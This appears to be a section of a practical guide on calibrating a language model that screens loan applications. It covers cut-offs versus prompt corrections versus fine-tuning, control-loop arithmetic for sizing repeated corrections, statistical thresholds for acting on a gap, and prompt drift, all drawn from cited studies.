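Fitting such a formula may not take many labels. *JudgeProfile* fitted 87 weights to the verdicts of LLM judges on single attributes, and in tests on three datasets the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. Repayment is noisier than many of those labels, but the bank's formula has only three unknown numbers. However, the bank's records omit the people it rejected, so the formula may not hold for applicants unlike its existing borrowers.

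The bank should keep the probabilities after it applies the cut-off. Murugaboopathy and colleagues used 1,000 expert labels to convert their grader's verdicts, and facts about each step, into probabilities that a step was sound. They then ranked alternative solutions to 7,348 mathematics problems by the average probability of their steps. The top solution was right 13.7 percentage points more often than when they ranked by the raw verdicts, and about as often as when they ranked by expert labels. Part of the gain came from breaking ties.

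Alternatively, the bank can put a classifier's estimate in the prompt. Datta and Prahallad trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 24,000 clients. Adding the forest's risk estimate to the prompt raised the language model's AUC from 0.72 to 0.78, while the forest alone reached 0.79.

Datta and Prahallad recommend the combination because it caught more defaulters than the random forest did. But the random forest flagged only 12% of clients, so it needed a lower cut-off. In a separate test on 6,000 clients, giving defaulters more weight in training raised the random forest's F1 score from 0.458 to 0.538. The combination had scored 0.524 on 2,000 of these clients. A conventional classifier with a well-chosen cut-off may be all the bank needs for applications that consist only of numbers and categories. Datta and Prahallad did not test free text, where a language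 model could contribute something the classifier lacks.

When the model returns a rating, a cut-off applied outside the model is the best first fix for an approval rate that is too low. This recommendation follows from arithmetic, and none of these studies compared a cut-off directly with a prompt message on the same loans. In the tests by Murugaboopathy and colleagues, mechanical corrections closed the rate gap but also discarded many correct flags, because only yes-or-no verdicts were available. Ratings avoid this problem to the extent that a higher rating means a better applicant.

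### When to train the model instead

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods of improving models through language by how long their effects last. Feedback in a prompt affects a single episode, while training changes every later answer. A trained correction also takes up no space in the prompt, but the bank must repeat the training when it switches models.

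Training can teach the model things that neither a cut-off nor a set of weights can express. The number of labels it needs depends on how noisy they are. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 500 examples for each task. The models' F1 scores on supplier ratings rose to 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.72 for the best prompt tried on a commercial model. But a fixed weighting scheme seems to have produced these ratings, so the examples contained little or no noise.

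*JudgeProfile* gives a better idea of what happens when the labels reflect varied preferences. It compared fine-tuning with a formula that reweighted each judge's own verdicts on single attributes. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on new pairs of answers from 17 datasets.

| Method and labels | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 256 per dataset | +1.91 | −0.31 | +0.17 | −2.10 |
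| Outside formula, 256 per dataset | +3.99 | +4.06 | +1.67 | +3.25 |
| Fine-tuning, all 35,156 | +9.15 | +6.76 | +4.86 | +1.57 |
| Outside formula, all 35,156 | +5.69 | +4.84 | +3.49 | +5.13 |

With 256 labels per dataset, or about 4,350 in total, the formula worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges, and fine-tuning made two of them worse. With all the labels, fine-tuning worked better for three. The formula could only change how much each attribute counted, while fine-tuning could also change how the judge read the answers or combined the attributes. In the loan example, the formula takes even less computation because most cues are already numbers, which the bank can use without a model to read them.

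Fine-tuning is therefore the better remedy when the model cannot identify what matters, the bank has many reliable labels, and the task will not change for some time. Murugaboopathy and colleagues likewise found that small trained models were somewhat better than prompt feedback at telling sound steps from unsound ones. This recommendation is based on experiments with models, but none involved training a language model on loans.

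A model can also be trained on written feedback. A single score can hide what was wrong, since a correct but wordy answer and a concise one full of typing errors may both get 0.8. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on answers paired with comments about them. Users then include in the prompt the comment they want the answer to earn. In pilot experiments, this matched or exceeded strong methods that use scores. The bank could train on its reviewers' comments, but it would need comments on many individual verdicts, and a reviewer who gives late payments too much weight would pass that error on to the model.

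Training would be a slow and expensive way to fix the bank's two faults, which only require changing two numbers. The bank would still have to set a cut-off, because a model trained only for accuracy may approve nearly everyone.

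## How large a correction to make, and how often

The bank's first correction will probably miss the target, whatever form of feedback the bank uses. The bank then has to decide whether to correct the model again, by how much, and after how many cases. Engineers who adjust machines face the same questions, and much of their arithmetic applies here too.

### The loop equation

In each round, the bank measures the model's error, asks for a change and measures again. Let k be the fraction of the error that the bank asks the model to remove, and let g be how far the model moves relative to the request. If the error is E, the bank asks for a change of kE and the model moves by gkE. This leaves

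new error = (1 − gk) × old error.

A model that does exactly what the bank asks has a g of 1. Grok's threshold moved about 3.4 times as far as necessary.

The bank's model approves 38% of applicants, and its threshold would have to fall by 1.18 standard deviations for it to approve 70%. The table shows the approval rate after each of three corrections, if g stays constant and the corrections accumulate.

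| g | k | First correction | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 49% | 56% | 60% |
| 3.4 | 1 | 99.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 3.4 | 0.3 | 70.5% | 70% | 70% |

If the model moves its threshold 3.4 times as far as asked and the bank always asks for the full change, the model approves nearly everyone, then rejects everyone, then approves everyone again. Its threshold is off by 1.18 standard deviations at first, then by 2.8, 6.8 and 16.3. Asking for 30% of the change corrects this model's threshold almost exactly, but only because 0.3 × 3.4 happens to be close to 1. A model that moves exactly as far as asked still has about a third of its original error after three 30% requests.

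The product gk determines what happens:

- Between 0 and 1, the error shrinks steadily.
- At 1, one correction removes it.
- Between 1 and 2, the model overshoots each time, but by less and less.
- At 2, it alternates between two equal and opposite errors.
- Above 2, each error is larger than the last, until the model gives every case the same answer.

*EWMA Run-to-Run Controllers with Gain Updating* (Wang and He, 2008) gives the same limits for chip factories, where software adjusts a machine's settings after each production run. The adjustments rely on the engineers' estimate of how strongly the machine responds to a setting. If each adjustment is meant to correct the whole error and the machine responds more than twice as strongly as estimated, the adjustments make the output worse.

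A k of 1 is therefore safe only if g is below 2, while a k of 0.3 is safe for any g up to about 6.7. With an unfamiliar model, the bank should start with a small request and calculate g from the result. It can then set k to 1/g for the next correction.

This assumes that g stays the same, which is unknown for Grok because nobody corrected it a second time. A model might instead move by the same amount whatever the size of the request, and then its g would rise as the error shrank. Once the error fell below half of that fixed step, any further correction would increase it.

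### Adjusting for chance

A model with exactly the right threshold will still approve more than 70% of some samples and less than 70% of others. The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel to show what happens when people correct for such variation. Someone drops a marble through the funnel onto a sheet of paper marked with a target, and the marble rolls to rest somewhere nearby. Georgantzas and Orsini, in *Tampering Dynamics*, describe four rules for aiming the next drop, an idea that Deming credited to Lloyd Nelson:

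1. Leave the funnel above the target.
2. Move the funnel from its present position by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction.
3. Do the same, but measure the move from the target instead of from the funnel's present position.
4. Place the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped.

Leaving the funnel alone works best. Under the second rule, if a marble lands two inches to the right by chance, the experimenter moves a well-aimed funnel two inches to the left. The next marble then misses by its own chance error plus this unnecessary shift. Because the two errors are independent, the variance doubles and the typical miss grows by 41%. The Deming Institute calls such adjustments "tampering" and gives the example of changing a company's policy after its latest employee survey.

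Smaller adjustments do less damage. If σ² is the variance due to chance alone, a formula that Wang and He give for the variance under repeated adjustment simplifies to

variance = σ² × 2 / (2 − gk).

When gk is 1, the variance doubles, as Deming described. It grows by only 18% when gk is 0.3, and quadruples when gk is 1.5.

The third rule resembles an easy mistake to make with prompts. Suppose the bank tells its model that it approves too few people, and the approval rate rises to 70%. The next check finds no gap, so the bank deletes the message. The rate falls back to 38%, because the model's parameters never changed. Replacing the message with one about the latest gap has a similar effect, because that gap was measured while the model was still reading the old message. The bank has to keep a correction that works, and any new wording has to cover the whole change from the original policy.

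Under the fourth rule, the funnel wanders farther and farther from the target. A model that treats its past verdicts as correct examples runs a similar risk.

Deming's lesson applies to a process that is stable and on target. *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* (Macgregor, 1990) points out that such processes are uncommon in industries with continuous production, where active control has worked well for decades. The bank's process may also drift, because the economy changes or the model's developer releases an update. Small corrections then fall behind. In Wang and He's analysis, the lasting error equals the drift per round divided by gk. If the gap grows by 1 point a month, a gk of 0.3 leaves the bank 3.3 points behind, compared with 1 point for a gk of 1.

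### When a gap is too small to mention

The standard error of a rate p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 70%, this is 6.5 percentage points on 50 cases and 1.4 points on 1,000. So a model whose true approval rate is 70% could easily approve 60% of a sample of 50.

To find out when a correction is worthwhile, let t be the true gap and s the standard error of the measured one. For small gaps, percentage points are almost proportional to distance on the threshold scale, so the loop equation applies to them too. After a correction, the expected squared gap is

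(1 − gk)²·t² + (gk)²·s².

The first term is the part of the true gap that remains, and the second is the error that comes from reacting to noise. The total is smaller than t², the squared gap without any correction, only if

t² > s² × gk / (2 − gk).

The bank doesn't know t, but the square of the measured gap averages t² + s². The measured gap should therefore be larger than s × √(2/(2 − gk)). The table gives this minimum for an approval rate near 70%.

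| gk | Minimum in standard errors | On 50 cases | On 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 7.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 1 | 1.4 | 9.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 13.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 1.9 | 4.5 | 29.0 points | 6.5 points |
| 2 or more | Never worthwhile | | |

Murugaboopathy and colleagues correct only gaps of more than two standard errors, a rule that therefore suits models that move up to 1.5 times as far as necessary. For a model that reacts to a full request as Grok does, no gap is large enough to justify one.

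These figures assume the 70% target is exact. If the approval rate and the true rate both come from the same n cases, the standard error of the gap is instead √((e − gap²)/n), where e is the share of wrong verdicts. For the bank's original test, that standard error is 1.5 points.

The cases must also be independent. Murugaboopathy and colleagues found that steps from the same mathematics problem tend to share errors. Accounting for this made the standard errors of their regressions 3 to 3.5 times as large, so for those regressions 1,000 steps provided only as much information as about 80 to 110 independent ones. A bank has the same problem if its sample contains several applications from each borrower.

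Frequent checks cause false alarms. If the model is on target and the bank tests it every month against a limit of two standard errors, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 43%. Pooling the cases helps more than reacting to each check, because 50 loans a month add up to 600 in a year, which lowers the standard error to 1.9 points.

If the original fault is constant, later corrections should also be smaller than the first. A rule by Frank Grubbs for setting up machines is to correct all of the first error, half of the second, a third of the third, and so on. When g is 1, this makes the total adjustment equal to the average of all the evidence so far. *The Harmonic Rule for Process Setup Adjustment with Quadratic Loss* (1998) finds that skipping small adjustments is especially attractive when the adjustments have random errors and the samples are large. Adding a sentence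 to a prompt is an adjustment with random error, because the sentence's effect is hard to predict.

### Whether words can set the size

The bank could try asking for a small change with the words "be slightly more lenient". *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested ten such words on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model read instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and chose what share of working time the task should get. The median share was 50% for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", 45% for "moderately", and between 60% and 70% for the five stronger words.

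When the prompt stated the current share, that share affected the result far more than the word did. The words still made a large difference when the share was low, but from a starting share of 75%, all ten words gave a median of 80%. At 89%, the model always made a small increase for the weaker words but never changed the share for "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly". "Drastically" usually raised it to about 91%. The study covers one model and one task, and people might not distinguish all ten words either.

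*ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026) measured how far two open models moved a colour in response to instructions such as "make it somewhat more red". For Qwen3-14B, the median step towards red was 1.1 units for "a little", 6.8 for "somewhat" and 76.3 for "much". The model almost always moved in the right direction, but if a colour needs 24 more units of red, the median step for "much" overshoots and increases the error from 24 units to about 52.

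Loyola and colleagues then chose the wording to suit each model. They measured the model's typical step for every word and direction on 32 colours. On 128 new colours, they used the word whose typical step was closest to the required change. For comparison, they also tried a fixed rule, with "a little" for small changes, "somewhat" for medium ones and "much" for large ones.

| Average remaining error | Direction only | Fixed rule | Words chosen from measured steps |
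|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.9 | 12.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.4 | 11.1 | 5.9 |

Adding words of degree by the fixed rule was no better than giving the direction alone, and for Gemma it was worse. Choosing the words from measured steps helped mainly by avoiding huge overshoots on the largest changes, and it made no difference in more than half the cases.

A smaller test with Qwen3-14B repeated the correction up to five times for each of 200 targets. The model got within 5 units of 148 targets when given only directions, and of 192 when the words came from measured steps. When given exact numbers, it reached all 200, usually on the first attempt.

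Tabach also found that the model followed exact numbers precisely. In both studies, though, the number described the answer itself, such as a colour coordinate. The equivalent for the bank is "add 8 points to this rating", which software can do without the model. "Approve 49% of applicants" instead describes a set of verdicts that the model never sees together. Numbers also don't always help when the model has to judge the amount itself. When Chang and colleagues asked for changes to texts, putting the request on a scale from 1 to 10 helped only slightly.

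The bank therefore cannot set k reliably with words alone, but it could test "slightly more lenient", "more lenient" and "much more lenient" on labelled applications and record how far each phrase moves the approval rate. These measurements would apply only to that model and prompt.

### Corrections that pile up

After a year of such repairs, the prompt might contain two remarks about strictness, one about savings and several exceptions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) calls the result prompt drift. Each change looks harmless, but together they can change the system's behaviour substantially. The paper recommends keeping every version with the reason for each change, and running the full set of tests before using a new version.

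Some agents save lessons from past tasks and read them later, so corrections can accumulate without anyone editing the prompt. In their survey, Tayal and colleagues warn that poor lessons spread mistakes to later tasks and that old ones mislead when conditions change. If the bank's model recorded "an applicant with large savings defaulted, so give savings less weight", it would turn one chance outcome into a standing rule.

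Automatic prompt optimisers show the same build-up. These programs have a language model study a prompt's errors and write new versions, then keep the version that scores best. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one optimiser, GEPA, which looks at three to eight errors per round, would need about 15 rounds to encounter every kind of error. Meanwhile, GEPA adds overlapping or contradictory rules for the errors it happens to encounter.

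ESPO, a method for revising prompts, first sorts all the errors into three to seven patterns. It then writes several new prompts. Some address the causes of the errors or add missing facts. Others merge rules without adding length, or weaken rules that apply too often. On seven benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, ESPO's prompts averaged 1,004 characters and 74.7% accuracy, compared with 1,878 characters and 70.9% for GEPA's. On one set of questions, a prompt of 1,008 characters did as well as one of 2,845.

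ESPO differs from GEPA in several ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra rules caused the harm. All methods also started from deliberately poor prompts, which left more room for improvement than a working prompt would. But the results show that much of the added text was unnecessary.

Choosing the best of many versions also tends to favour one that scored well by chance. Liu and colleagues describe optimisers that compare about ten prompts on about 30 cases. At 75% accuracy, a score on 30 cases has a standard error of 8 points. If ten prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the winner would look about 12 points better than it is. ESPO therefore draws 20 random resamples of the 30 cases and picks the prompt that wins most often. Without this step, writing more varied prompts lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. If the 30 cases are untypical, resampling cannot correct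 for that, and only new cases can reveal it.

In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) measured how much picking the best-scoring prompt overstates improvement in a real product. They revised a mental health chatbot's prompt over eight rounds, testing each set of candidates on users for about 48 hours and measuring how many users came back the next day. In one round no candidate beat the old prompt, so they kept it. The winners' combined gain was estimated at 29.4%, but this fell to 13.2% after correction for having picked the luckiest results. Only two of the eight rounds gave a clear result on their own. Small corrections can therefore add up to a real gain, but this chatbot had thousands of conversations per round, far more data than a bank with 50 labelled loans has.

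Advice differs on how to edit a prompt that already works. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) instructs its optimising agent to keep what works, sort the failures into categories and add a strategy for each, but never to copy test cases into the prompt. Liu and colleagues also start by sorting the failures, but they let some of the new versions remove or merge rules. The bank can combine the two approaches by keeping one sentence for each fault and rewriting that sentence instead of adding another.

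Bad lessons can also ruin a model when they are used to update its parameters. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Across 97 two-week runs of a shopping task, models ended up worse when a larger share of these lessons were failures (a rank correlation of −0.81). One judge counted polite thanks as approval, and three of its five models collapsed after the first night. A more careful judge kept four of five models close to the best possible result for two weeks. In longer runs they declined too, although their lessons stayed clean, which Kongsilp attributes to having too few lessons. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and the users were simulated, so the figures may not apply to notes in a large model's prompt.

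### A procedure for the bank

1. **Measure the gap and the discrimination separately.** Take about 1,000 labelled applications and count approvals among good and bad applicants. If the model approves both groups about equally often, a message about strictness cannot help. When Dong and colleagues made models readier to act, accuracy rose for those that had been too reluctant and fell for those that had been too ready.

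2. **Leave small gaps alone.** Correct a gap only if it exceeds two standard errors and is large enough to matter to the business.

3. **Make one change.** If the model returns ratings, move the cut-off in the software, where g is 1 as long as the ratings stay the same. Otherwise, ask for about a third of the change, and replace any earlier sentence about the same fault with one that covers the whole correction so far.

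4. **Measure again on fresh cases.** Run the old and new prompts on the same new applications. Suppose 60 verdicts change, 45 for the better and 15 for the worse. The difference of 30 is about four times what chance would typically produce, although a separate comparison of two accuracy figures might have missed it. Include enough applicants of the types that the model already judged correctly to notice if those verdicts change.

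5. **Keep the change or undo it.** Keep it if the gap has shrunk, the model still separates good applicants from bad ones as well as before, and the types that were already right have not become worse. Otherwise, restore the old prompt.

6. **Correct again only if a clear gap remains.** Calculate g from the first change and use it to choose the size of the next. Murugaboopathy and colleagues found that one round brought most of the available gain, so the bank may not need a second.
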